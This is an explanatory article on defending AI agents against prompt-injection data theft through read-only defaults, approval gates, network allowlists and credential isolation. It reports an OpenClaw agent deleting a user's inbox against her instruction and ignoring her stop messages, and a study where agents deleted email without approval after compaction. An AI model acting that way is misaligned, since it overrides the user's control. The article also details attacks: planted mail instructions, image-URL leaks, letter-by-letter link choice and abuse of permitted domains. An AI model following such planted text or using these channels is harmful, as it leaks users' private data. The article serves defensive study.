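# Read-only defaults and approval of write actions in AI agents as a defence against data theft

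## What does read-only by default mean, and which attack does it answer?

Read-only by default is a permission arrangement for AI agents, which are language models that operate software on a user's behalf. The agent may search and open whatever its user has given it access to. Before it changes or deletes anything, or sends a message to an outsider, a check outside the model holds the action until a person, a written rule or a second AI model allows it. Developers use this arrangement to guard against mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, and against data theft by prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. If the instructions make the agent send private data to someone who has no right to them, the theft is called exfiltration.

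### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces text, and the person using it decides what to do next. An agent is a language model connected to software that can act. Its developer supplies a list of tools, which are named functions with short descriptions. These tools might search the inbox, open a file or send a message. To use one, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, with the function's name and arguments. For example, it might request a search for the word "invoice" in last week's mail. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop may repeat a few times or hundreds of times.

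*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by its ability to keep state over many turns, plan, and change its environment through tools. Chu also observes that a combination of actions can cause harm even when the agent had permission to take each one. The data theft described below happens this way.

The model has access only through the surrounding software, which usually logs in to a mail server or file store with credentials the user has granted. Permissions are therefore set in two places. The developer chooses which tools to offer the model, and the login behind each tool has a scope that limits what the tool can do. With a read-only scope, the software can fetch messages, but any attempt to send one fails regardless of what the model writes.

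### Reads, writes and outward actions

A read action is a tool call meant to retrieve information without changing anything. A write action creates, changes or deletes something. An outward action is a tool call that can carry data outside the systems the user trusts, whatever the tool is called. No action is both a read and a write, but either kind can be outward. For example, sending an email and deleting one are both writes, but only sending carries data out.

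| Tool call by a mail assistant | Changes something? | Can carry data out? | Under a read-only default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | No | No | Runs |
| Open an attached contract | No | No | Runs |
| Delete a message | Yes | No | Waits for approval |
| Add an entry to the user's own calendar | Yes | No | Waits for approval |
| Send a message to an outsider | Yes | Yes | Waits for approval |
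| Fetch a web page whose address the agent composed | No | Yes | Runs, unless the designer treats it as outward |

The web page in the last row is a known gap because its address can contain stolen text. The check on calls that wait is called an approval gate, and the person who decides is called a reviewer.

Designers disagree about how many write actions should need approval. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a mail assistant that needs no approval for messages within the user's own organisation. It concludes that this design would still prevent exfiltration, but that an attacker could use the assistant to ask a colleague to approve something sensitive or to ignore an alert. An attacker might also want the assistant to delete an urgent message or move it to a folder the user never opens. Requiring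 approval only for messages that leave the organisation is enough if theft is the only concern. Requiring it for all writes also covers these other attacks, but interrupts the user more often.

Computer security had most of the parts of this arrangement by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that the system refuses any access the designer hasn't listed as permitted. If the designer leaves out something legitimate, somebody is blocked and soon complains, but an omission from a list of prohibitions can let something through for years. Saltzer and Schroeder also used the term "prescript" for a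 rule that brings in human judgement before the system grants access.

The simplest way to apply least privilege is to remove the mail assistant's send function. That is the better choice for an assistant that only summarises mail, which needs no approval gate. But most users also want the assistant to reply to people sometimes, so nobody can settle the right privileges before the task begins. An approval gate deals with this by granting the privilege for one action at a time.

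These principles guard against what OWASP, an open community of security practitioners known for its ranked lists of software risks, now calls excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the output to go wrong. The causes are excessive functionality (a document reader that can also delete documents), excessive permissions (a database login that can alter records when the task requires only queries) and excessive autonomy (deletion without the user's confirmation). An approval gate addresses only excessive autonomy, so the developer has to remove unneeded tools and permissions separately.

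OWASP (2026) tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents for its 2026 list, and excessive agency came third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it was sixth in the previous edition. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Prompt injection stayed first, though practitioners rank it higher than the number of known incidents would suggest.

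### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of every message it has opened as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words it computes with. Unlike an office assistant reading a stranger's letter, it has no separate knowledge of who wrote each part. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, pointed out that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but that they will follow any instructions that reach them, whatever the source. Willison had earlier coined the term prompt injection for attacks that exploit this, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

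Prompt injection may be harder to prevent than SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database. Developers now prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the text to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. A model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and has no built-in division between data and instructions, so it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

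David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges can induce to misuse its own privileges. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary program with this flaw. Where they cannot, they must limit what the deputy can do, using safeguards in conventional software that do not depend on the model's judgement. An approval gate is one such safeguard, provided that the approval decision is sound.

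Developers try to show models who is speaking by marking each stretch of text with a role label (user, tool output, the model's own reasoning) and training the model to obey some roles and only consult others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the labels work inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation in which every word carried the user label. On the open model gpt-oss-20b, style overrode the label, as the classifiers gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning and a 2 per cent probability of being user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success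 rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70 per cent where they measured the most.

Newer models still resist the plain form of the attack well. In the agent experiment by Ye and colleagues, standard injections succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26 per cent. Injections that also imitated the model's reasoning style succeeded in 56 to 70 per cent. The experiment covered OpenAI models up to the GPT-5 generation, which stronger models have since replaced. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and all the attempts failed. Willison took this as a sign that the laboratories' training is working, but still advised against relying on it wherever an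 injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

That advice seems right for mail. An attacker can send the same message to many people at almost no cost, and a 2 per cent success rate over ten thousand inboxes would still yield two hundred thefts. Resistance in the model helps by reducing the number of attempts that reach the gate, but the gate is still needed.

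### A theft from an inbox

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to summarise the week's unread messages. The assistant can search the mailbox, open messages and attachments, and send mail. One unread message, from a stranger, contains a passage telling the assistant to find a contract and send it to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the theft proceeds in four steps.

1. Planted text. The attacker needs no password, only the user's email address. The assistant opens the message because it cannot summarise the inbox otherwise.
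2. Hijacked plan. The stranger's passage is now part of the text from which the model chooses its next step, and the model turns from summarising to looking for a contract. Nothing has left the mailbox at this point and no setting has changed.
3. Private read. The assistant searches for the contract and opens it. The user is entitled to read the contract, so the assistant's login is too, and the call looks like any other search.
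4. Outward send. The assistant calls the send function with the stranger's address and the contract attached. Without a gate the message goes out in seconds. The assistant can then return to its task and deliver a perfectly good summary.

With an approval gate, the software around the model holds each outgoing message until the user approves it. A user who asked for a summary and instead sees a request to email a contract to an unknown address has good reason to refuse, and if they do, the contract is not sent.

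The approval gate does not prevent the first three steps. The assistant has still read the planted text, its plan has still changed, and the contract's contents are still in its context. It may try to send the message again or look for another way to send the data out. It may also put something false or harmful into the summary, such as a link for the user to click. An approval gate is therefore a means of containment, meant to limit the consequences to the mailbox when an injection works.

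OWASP works through almost the same case and recommends three remedies: a mail tool with no send function, a login with read-only scope, or a requirement that the user review every draft and press "send". The first two prevent the agent from sending any mail, legitimate or not. The third keeps the send function but requires the user's approval for each message. OWASP adds that limiting the number of messages per hour would reduce the damage. That might help against bulk theft of a mailbox, but it would not stop an attacker from stealing a single contract in one message.

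Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. An approval gate does not meet this standard, because planted text can still trigger a request and the user can still approve it. The researchers therefore consider user confirmation good practice for every agent, but claim strong protection only for designs that separate untrusted text from the choice of actions.

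David C quotes with approval a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger who writes to the user has no right to search the user's mailbox. Read strictly, the rule would therefore stop an assistant that had opened the stranger's message from reading private data as well as from sending it out, and the assistant could no longer look anything up for its user. Read-only by default is a compromise between this rule and an unrestricted agent. It keeps the assistant useful by letting it continue reading after someone else's text may have influenced it, but preventing data theft then depends entirely on controlling the actions that can send data out.

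### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, published in June 2025, explains why outward channels matter. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because without private data there is nothing to steal, an agent that reads only trusted text receives no planted instructions, and an agent without an outward channel has nowhere to send the data it collects.

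A mail assistant meets all three conditions with a single tool, because an inbox holds private data, any stranger can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. Without the private data or the strangers' messages, the assistant would be of little use. This is why Willison considers the outward channel by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful.

A system can restrict the third condition, an outbound channel, by blocking messages or by asking a reviewer to approve them. OpenAI chose blocking for Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to individual ChatGPT users in June 2026 and which limits outbound network requests that could transfer data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that injected instructions can still affect the model's behaviour. Willison welcomed the feature because its limits are deterministic, meaning that they work the same way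 every time and no AI system evaluates them. An approval gate only weakens the third condition, because the channel stays open for any message the reviewer allows. The user can still send mail through the agent, but the protection depends on how well the reviewer judges each message.

The protection also covers only the channels that the designer has recognised. According to Willison, the possible channels are almost limitless, since a tool that loads an image or offers a link for the user to click can pass information on. He describes an incident in January 2026 involving the mail application Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted message made the application submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal and medical, to an attacker's online form. The attack matched the inbox theft described above until the last step. The data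 left when the application loaded an image, so a gate on the send function would not have stopped it. Superhuman has since fixed the fault.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source AI tool for writing software. Its makers count about five million installations. Its code is on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask a question. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger the agent, and that the agent had access to a shell, a tool that runs whatever command it receives.

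The maintainers had limited the agent's GitHub login to reading the code and writing to issues, so it could not change the code. But the agent's shell ran on a machine that shared a cache of ready-made software components with the job that built Cline's nightly release. Someone who gained control of the agent through the text of an issue could plant altered components in that cache. The nightly job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline's software to its users, would later load them.

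The security researcher Adnan Khan, whose *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) is the fullest account, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and sent several further messages, but received no answer. He made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong one, so a credential for npm, a public registry of software packages, remained valid. On 17 February an unknown party used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. That version stayed available for about eight hours. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. The editor extensions, which most people use, were unaffected.

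It is not certain that the intruder came in through the agent. Khan had demonstrated the injection on a copy of the project and found traces of a tampered cache in Cline's nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February, but could only call the agent the most obvious way in. If that was the route, the agent read a public issue, and its permission to use the shell allowed the intruder to take publishing credentials.

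Unlike in the inbox theft, the agent never needed to see the credentials or send them to anyone. It only had to change a file, and a different job sent the credentials out hours later. Requiring approval only for outgoing messages would not have prevented this. A default that holds every write for approval, and counts shell commands as writes, would have stopped the first command until a maintainer had reviewed it. For an agent that answers issues unattended, removing the shell is simpler. Khan recommended restricting the agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needed, and Cline has promised to limit any future automation to "read-only operations with no shell access".

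Cline did have an approval gate, but it was on production releases. The company told Khan that these required a maintainer's approval and that this had helped reduce the exposure. However, the nightly job's credentials had the same publishing rights as the production ones, because the extension marketplaces issue credentials per publisher and npm issues them per package. Anyone with a nightly credential could therefore publish a production release directly, without a maintainer's approval.

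## Can an agent that only reads still leak data?

An agent can leak data without changing anything, because reading from someone else's computer means sending it a request, and that request can contain private data. If only write actions need approval, the agent can still send such requests without it. Cline had a similar gap in its release process, which required approval for production releases but left another route to publication open.

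The term "read-only" blurs the distinction security engineers make between integrity (nobody changes data without permission) and confidentiality (data reach only the people entitled to them). Requiring approval for write actions protects the integrity of the user's files and accounts, but it protects their confidentiality only where a thief would need a write action to get the data out. An agent that can open any web page but cannot alter anything threatens only confidentiality, while one that can delete files on a computer with no network connection threatens only integrity.

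### What a web request gives away

Programs fetch web pages using HTTP, the web's request protocol. Each request specifies a method, such as GET to retrieve a page, POST to submit something, or DELETE to have the server remove something. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), defines safe methods, which include GET but not POST, as those that are essentially read-only, meaning that the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server.

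This definition concerns changes on the server and doesn't limit what the sender discloses. A GET request must include the page's address, which can end in parameters, such as the words a person typed into a search box. Whoever runs the server receives the whole address, and most web servers log it. If an agent requests a page on an attacker's site and includes an account number in the parameters, the attacker can read the number in the log, even if the page doesn't exist.

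An address usually has room for a few thousand characters, so a thief who wants to send more needs several requests. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, June 2026) defines a safe method without that limit, because its requests carry enclosed content, much as POST requests do. The method suits searches too long to fit into an address, but a network filter that let every safe method through would also let through an entire document in a single request.

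Some servers change stored data in response to GET requests, which are nominally read-only. The Superhuman attack sent emails to a Google Form by loading an image, which uses a GET request. Willison explains that Google Forms stored whatever data arrived that way.

Developers who configure internet access for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can choose which domains and which HTTP methods to permit, as a screenshot in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows. Permitting only safe methods makes it less likely that the agent will change something on another site, but only the list of domains limits who can receive the user's data.

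### Fetches, searches and displayed output

The most direct way for such an agent to leak data is through a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic restricts this tool in its Claude chat application to exact addresses that the user has typed or that its search tool has returned. If the model follows planted instructions to add private data to an address and open it, the software refuses. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and in July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way to exploit this. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, each leading to another such set, and planted a pretext for the model to spell out the user's name by following them. The model revealed the user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose, without composing an address itself. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following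 links in pages it has fetched.

A choice among 26 links conveys about 4.7 bits, enough to identify one letter, so leaking an eight-letter name takes eight fetches, while a 25,000-character contract would take about 25,000. Restricting addresses in this way therefore made bulk theft impractical but left short secrets exposed.

An agent can also leak data through its search queries. Each query goes to the company that runs the search engine, and a user who is happy for that company to see ordinary searches may not want it to see a passage from a medical letter. Attackers normally cannot read queries sent to a large search engine, but they can read those sent to a search service they run.

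Look-up tools from outside developers can also leak data. Many applications connect models to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which each tool runs on a server that receives the arguments of every call. A currency converter changes nothing, but its operator sees whatever the agent enters as the amount. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the standard, recommends that applications show users the inputs before each call "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The recommendation covers reads as well as writes.

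Data can also leave after the agent has finished, when an application displays its output. Formatted text can include an image by giving its address, which the application fetches to show the image. If the model has put private data into the address, the server receives that data. The agent makes no outward tool call, so the approval gate is not triggered. A link in the output normally sends data only when someone clicks it, but some messaging applications automatically fetch the linked page to show a preview.

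### The Copilot Cowork case

Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft 365, works with the user's own permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it "asks for your permission before taking sensitive actions", such as sending an email or posting in Teams. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026), the security company PromptArmor showed that the agent sent messages to the user's own account immediately, without asking, and that users had no setting to change this.

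In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user had uploaded a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task that people often find online. Five of its 81 lines were planted. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, the agent loaded the skill and followed the planted lines. It looked up recent files and obtained a pre-authenticated download link for each, which let anyone with the link download the file without logging in. The agent then sent the user a recap in Teams, with images whose addresses contained the links. When the user opened the message, Teams loaded the images, and the attacker's server received the links. The user had approved nothing, and the log of the agent's steps did not show the text of the message.

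The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor ran it with automatic model selection, which switched between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then confirmed that it worked with Opus 4.7 alone, which collected more documents. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But the flaw was in the approval rules, so any successful injection could have exploited it, whatever the model. PromptArmor adds that a weekly recap is the sort of task people schedule, and a scheduled task would repeat the theft with no user there to stop it.

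Microsoft mistakenly classified the message by its addressee. Sending a message is a write action, so a strict read-only default would have held it for approval. A message with remote images also sends data to whoever runs the image servers, so exempting messages to oneself is unsafe, even though it seems reasonable to let users see their own data. To classify a tool call correctly, a designer has to consider every computer that will receive data because of it, including those contacted later, when somebody opens the result.

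The same applies to the mail assistant that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered. An approval rule that exempts internal messages prevents exfiltration only if the programs that display them load nothing from outside the organisation.

Obtaining a download link looks like a read because it leaves the file unchanged, but anyone with the link can access the file. The attacker therefore only had to fit a short link into the image address instead of the file's contents.

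### Sorting tools into reads and writes

An approval gate needs a way to identify which calls to hold, and an agent's tools may come from many developers. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside parties. If the hints are missing, applications should treat the tool as one that writes, makes destructive changes and deals with outside parties. MCP's maintainers (2026) report that many servers provide no hints and that applications vary in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults. Applications most often use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. For example, an application might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically but ask before running a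 destructive one.

The hints separate whether a tool changes data from whether it contacts outside systems. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, defines read-only tools as those that do not create, update or delete data in any system, and gives web search as an example of an open-world tool. An honest developer would therefore label web search both read-only and open-world. In the maintainers' examples, an application might skip confirmation for read-only tools and check the output of open-world tools for untrusted content. An application that did only this would run the search without asking and check the results but not the query, which could contain private data. The maintainers also mention a rule that would close this gap, which is to block open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data.

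A hint is also unreliable if its server is, because a malicious developer can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked during the original review how an application could use a hint that it cannot trust. Hints are most useful to a company that runs its own servers and so can trust them. The maintainers say that, in practice, most applications trust any server the user has installed. They recommend network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, for a guarantee against exfiltration. The protocol's interest group on these hints is still considering whether to standardise more of them.

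Designers can also sort tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), a defence for agents built on small language models, counts a tool as read-only if the first verb in its name and the first in its description are both on a list of read verbs, such as "get" and "search". A verb such as "send" or "pay" in either place makes it a write tool, and the software refuses any tool it cannot classify. The results matched a separate model's labels for all 74 tools in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, chat, banking and travel services. But this method depends on the names and descriptions being truthful, which Xu and colleagues assume.

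CapLite also refuses to fetch an address that the user's request doesn't contain, even when a read-only tool makes the call. To test this, Xu and colleagues planted instructions to fetch an attacker's address with a read-only tool, and made 168 attempts across eight open models. The attack succeeded 85 times against agents with no defence, 69 times against IPIGuard, which fixes a plan of tool calls before the agent reads any results, and 21 times against Progent, which checks calls against rules that the model writes. Both defences come with a list of pre-approved read tools, which probably explains some of these leaks. No attempt succeeded against CapLite. The experiment covers small models and one simulated environment, but it is direct evidence that a defence can restrict writes and still let data out through reads.

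A third method is to have a language model classify each tool. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a classifier that reads a tool's name, description and list of inputs, then assigns the tool one or more of ten kinds of action, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending. Three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases, and agreed closely. Yan used 20 to refine the classifier's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

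On those 100 unseen tools, the classifier's full set of labels exactly matched the human labels for 69.0 per cent, and it identified the main action for 90.0 per cent. On all 120 tools, it also identified the main action for 90.0 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for keyword matching and 75.8 per cent for sorting tools into broad read, write and administrator permissions, as many logins do.

Yan then simulated a user who sets a "never" rule for one kind of action. The classifier missed 14 per cent of the tools the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11 per cent, because the classifier was confident about most of its mistakes. These referrals also raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent. When Yan ran ten difficult tools through the classifier ten times each, five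 received different action labels across runs.

These rates come from a deliberately difficult set, so the classifier would probably do better on a typical collection of tools. But all the descriptions were honest, and Yan did not test any written to mislead it. Yan concludes that the classifier is "not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own". That seems right, particularly since an attacker needs only one misclassified tool.

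Even a perfect classifier of this kind would miss some leaks. Yan's labels record whether an action affects other people, money or the physical world, and fetching a web page may affect none of these but still send data to the page's owner. The classifier also labels each tool once, without using the arguments of individual calls, so a fetch that opens a newspaper's front page gets the same label as one that sends an account number to a stranger.

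### Restricting where data can go

Network restrictions avoid much of this sorting problem. The software around the agent, or the network it runs on, permits connections only to listed destinations and refuses the rest, so it does not matter whether the tool was labelled a read or a write. The difficulty is choosing the list. Willison has collected several cases in which researchers sent data out through a permitted destination:

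- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect to Anthropic's own programming interface. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that planted text could make the agent upload the user's files there with the attacker's access key, which put them in the attacker's account.
- Superhuman permitted images from Google's document service, which also hosts forms that anyone can create.
- Salesforce permitted images from a domain whose registration had lapsed. In 2025 researchers at Noma Security registered it and received customers' contact details from the company's sales agent.
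- Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, permitted a site whose purpose is to record incoming requests for whoever set up the recording.

In each case the domain was on the list, but an outsider could read data sent to it. A destination is safe only if the user trusts everyone who can collect the data sent there. That excludes most large services where anyone can open an account, unless the filter can also check which account receives the data.

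Blocking remote images closes the channel used against Copilot Cowork, but only if the block applies wherever people read the agent's output. In that attack, the images loaded in Teams, so blocking them in the agent's own window would not have helped. Fetching images through an intermediary server doesn't help either, because the server still passes the address on to the attacker. PromptArmor instead recommends limiting what the agent can collect. Administrators can block file downloads from sensitive sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, which prevents the agent from obtaining download links. Users can then view those files only in a browser, and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel.

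OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, available to organisations since February 2026, restricts ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages. OpenAI says that no live requests therefore leave its network and the owner of a page learns nothing from the visit. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT also may not show images in ordinary responses or retrieve them from the web, and cannot download files for analysis. Deep research (long web investigations) and agent mode are unavailable. Users also cannot approve network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, so an attacker cannot use planted text to persuade them to click "allow" and cause a leak.

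Connected applications are harder to restrict because people need them for work. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators choose which actions to permit, and OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the effects. It advises against allowing any action, even reads, in an application they do not trust. In a trusted application, it considers reads less risky than writes, but warns that reads can still supply the data an attacker wants to steal. It also advises against allowing writes unless administrators are confident that an attacker cannot see the result. Whether an attacker can see the result is a better test for confidentiality than whether an action reads or writes. Administrators applying this test to a Teams message with remote images would have asked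 whether an attacker could see the effects of sending it.

OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode leaves the model exposed to planted text and might still let data escape through permitted applications, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. It does not affect network access in Codex, and users can switch it off for a single chat. OpenAI describes it as unnecessary for most people, understandably given how much it removes. Anyone who wants an agent to carry out tasks on live websites cannot use it, and still needs a gate that covers outward reads.

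The following table applies both tests to common tools, assuming that each works as described and that no network restriction is in place.

| Tool | Changes state? | Can carry data out? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file on the user's computer | No | No |
| Query a company's own database with a read-only login | No | No |
| Search the web | No | Yes, to the search provider |
| Fetch a live web page | Not normally | Yes, to whoever runs the site |
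| Open a stored copy of a web page | No | Not to whoever runs the site |
| Look something up through an outside developer's tool | No | Yes, to the tool's operator |
| Display an answer with a remote image | No | Yes, when the image loads |
| Display an answer with a link | No | Yes, on a click or an automatic preview |
| Delete a file on the user's computer | Yes | No |
| Edit a document in a shared folder | Yes | Yes, to everyone with access |
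| Send a message to the user's own inbox | Yes | Yes, if opening it loads remote content |
| Invite an outside guest to a meeting | Yes | Yes, to the guest |
| Run a shell command | Often | Yes |

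## How is a write action held until it is approved?

An approval gate works because a tool call is only a request until the software around the model runs it. The gate checks the call before the software sends it to the mail server or the file store.

### One call through the gate

In the inbox theft, planted text leads a mail assistant to request permission to email a contract to a stranger. With an approval gate in place, the request passes through four stages.

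1. Proposal. The model writes the name of the send function and its arguments, which are the stranger's address, some text and the file.
2. Matching. The gate compares the call with a list of rules. A rule may cover one tool, a kind of action such as deleting, or particular arguments, such as a recipient outside the organisation.
3. Outcome. The gate allows the call, denies it, or asks a reviewer and holds the call in the meantime.
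4. Execution. If the gate or the reviewer allows the call, the gate passes it to an executor, the only component that has the credential for the mail server. Otherwise the model receives a notice of refusal and the mail server receives nothing.

The following pseudocode shows the decision. It denies calls to unknown tools and calls that cause an error, and requests approval for calls that no rule covers.

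```
function handle(proposed_call):
    try:
        call = frozen_copy(proposed_call)
        tool = known_tools.find(call.name)
        if tool is missing or call.arguments are invalid:
            decision = DENY
        else:
            matches = rules.matching(tool, call.arguments)
            if matches is empty:
                decision = ASK
            else:
                decision = strictest(matches)   # DENY, then ASK, then ALLOW

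        if decision is ASK:
            answer = reviewer.decide(call)
            decision = ALLOW if answer is YES else DENY   # silence means no
    except any error:
        decision = DENY

    if decision is ALLOW:
        return executor.run(call)    # only the executor has the credential
    return "refused"
```

A frozen copy of the call ensures that the executor runs what the reviewer saw. If no reviewer is available, the software can refuse the call or store the request for a later decision.

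The gate applies the strictest matching rule because, if it stopped at the first rule that allowed a call, a broad permission for the whole mail tool could override a narrow ban on emailing outsiders. *Agent Permissions* describes the same precaution in summon-claude, a small open-source project that sends approval requests to the chat service Slack. The software checks its list of tools that need approval before looking at any broader permission in the user's settings. It also requests approval for tools that are on no list, and denies every write to the project-tracking service Jira without asking.

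Yan built a gate as a proxy, a program that relays calls between the agent and the server that runs its tools. The proxy also applies the strictest rule, but it refers errors and doubtful classifications to the user. This suits a user who is present and would rather answer a question than have the task fail. Refusing the call is safer when the gate does not recognise the tool, because the reviewer has little basis for a decision.

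### Why telling the agent to ask first is not enough

A simpler method is to write "ask me before you change anything" in the agent's instructions, but the agent may not comply. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the altered version of Cline had installed. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting her inbox.

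A screenshot of the conversation shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 telling it to stop. The agent kept running commands, including one to move everything older than 15 February to the trash except messages on a list to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reports that she called what happened a "rookie mistake".

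Yue says the instruction disappeared during compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left the instruction out. CoClaw, an archive of material about OpenClaw, points out that OpenClaw's documentation does not confirm this. The documentation already described approval features, but it does not show which of them Yue had set up.

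An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the explanation plausible. The researchers gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

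The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 per cent), although the second figure rests on only those two sessions. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction explains most of the failures, but an agent that has just received it may still ignore it.

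Newer models may obey instructions more reliably, but no model can obey one that is no longer in its input. In a wider test with chats, tool use and long research tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the compaction methods kept an average of 17 per cent of such instructions. Results varied greatly, and one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent depending on the setting. Adding a component that copies the user's constraints into a separate list and attaches it to each summary kept more than 90 per cent of them. A model given the summary and list chose the compliant answer in 93 to 96 per cent of test questions. That would be an improvement for style preferences, but it is not reliable enough for an instruction that protects an inbox.

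Yue's agent was not under attack, but an attacker can plant text that tells the model to disregard its instructions or claims that the user has already approved the action. Neither planted text nor summarising affects a gate in ordinary software, because its rules are not part of the text that the model reads or the software summarises. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were also just more text for it to act on, whereas a stop control in the gate could have refused every further call, whatever the model did next.

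### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A gate outside the model offers little protection if the agent can go around it. Suppose the mail assistant also has a shell, and the password for the mail server is in a file on the same machine. Even if the gate holds every call to the send function, the agent can read the password and contact the mail server directly. An agent that can edit the gate's rules can also get around it by changing one line.

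Developers therefore run the agent in a sandbox and keep the credential with the executor. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* describes this arrangement for Claude Tag, which lets people in a Slack channel give tasks to Claude. The sandbox does not contain the agent's credentials, and the system limits where the agent's requests can go. For some services, a short-lived signed token proves the agent's identity, so there is no permanent key to steal.

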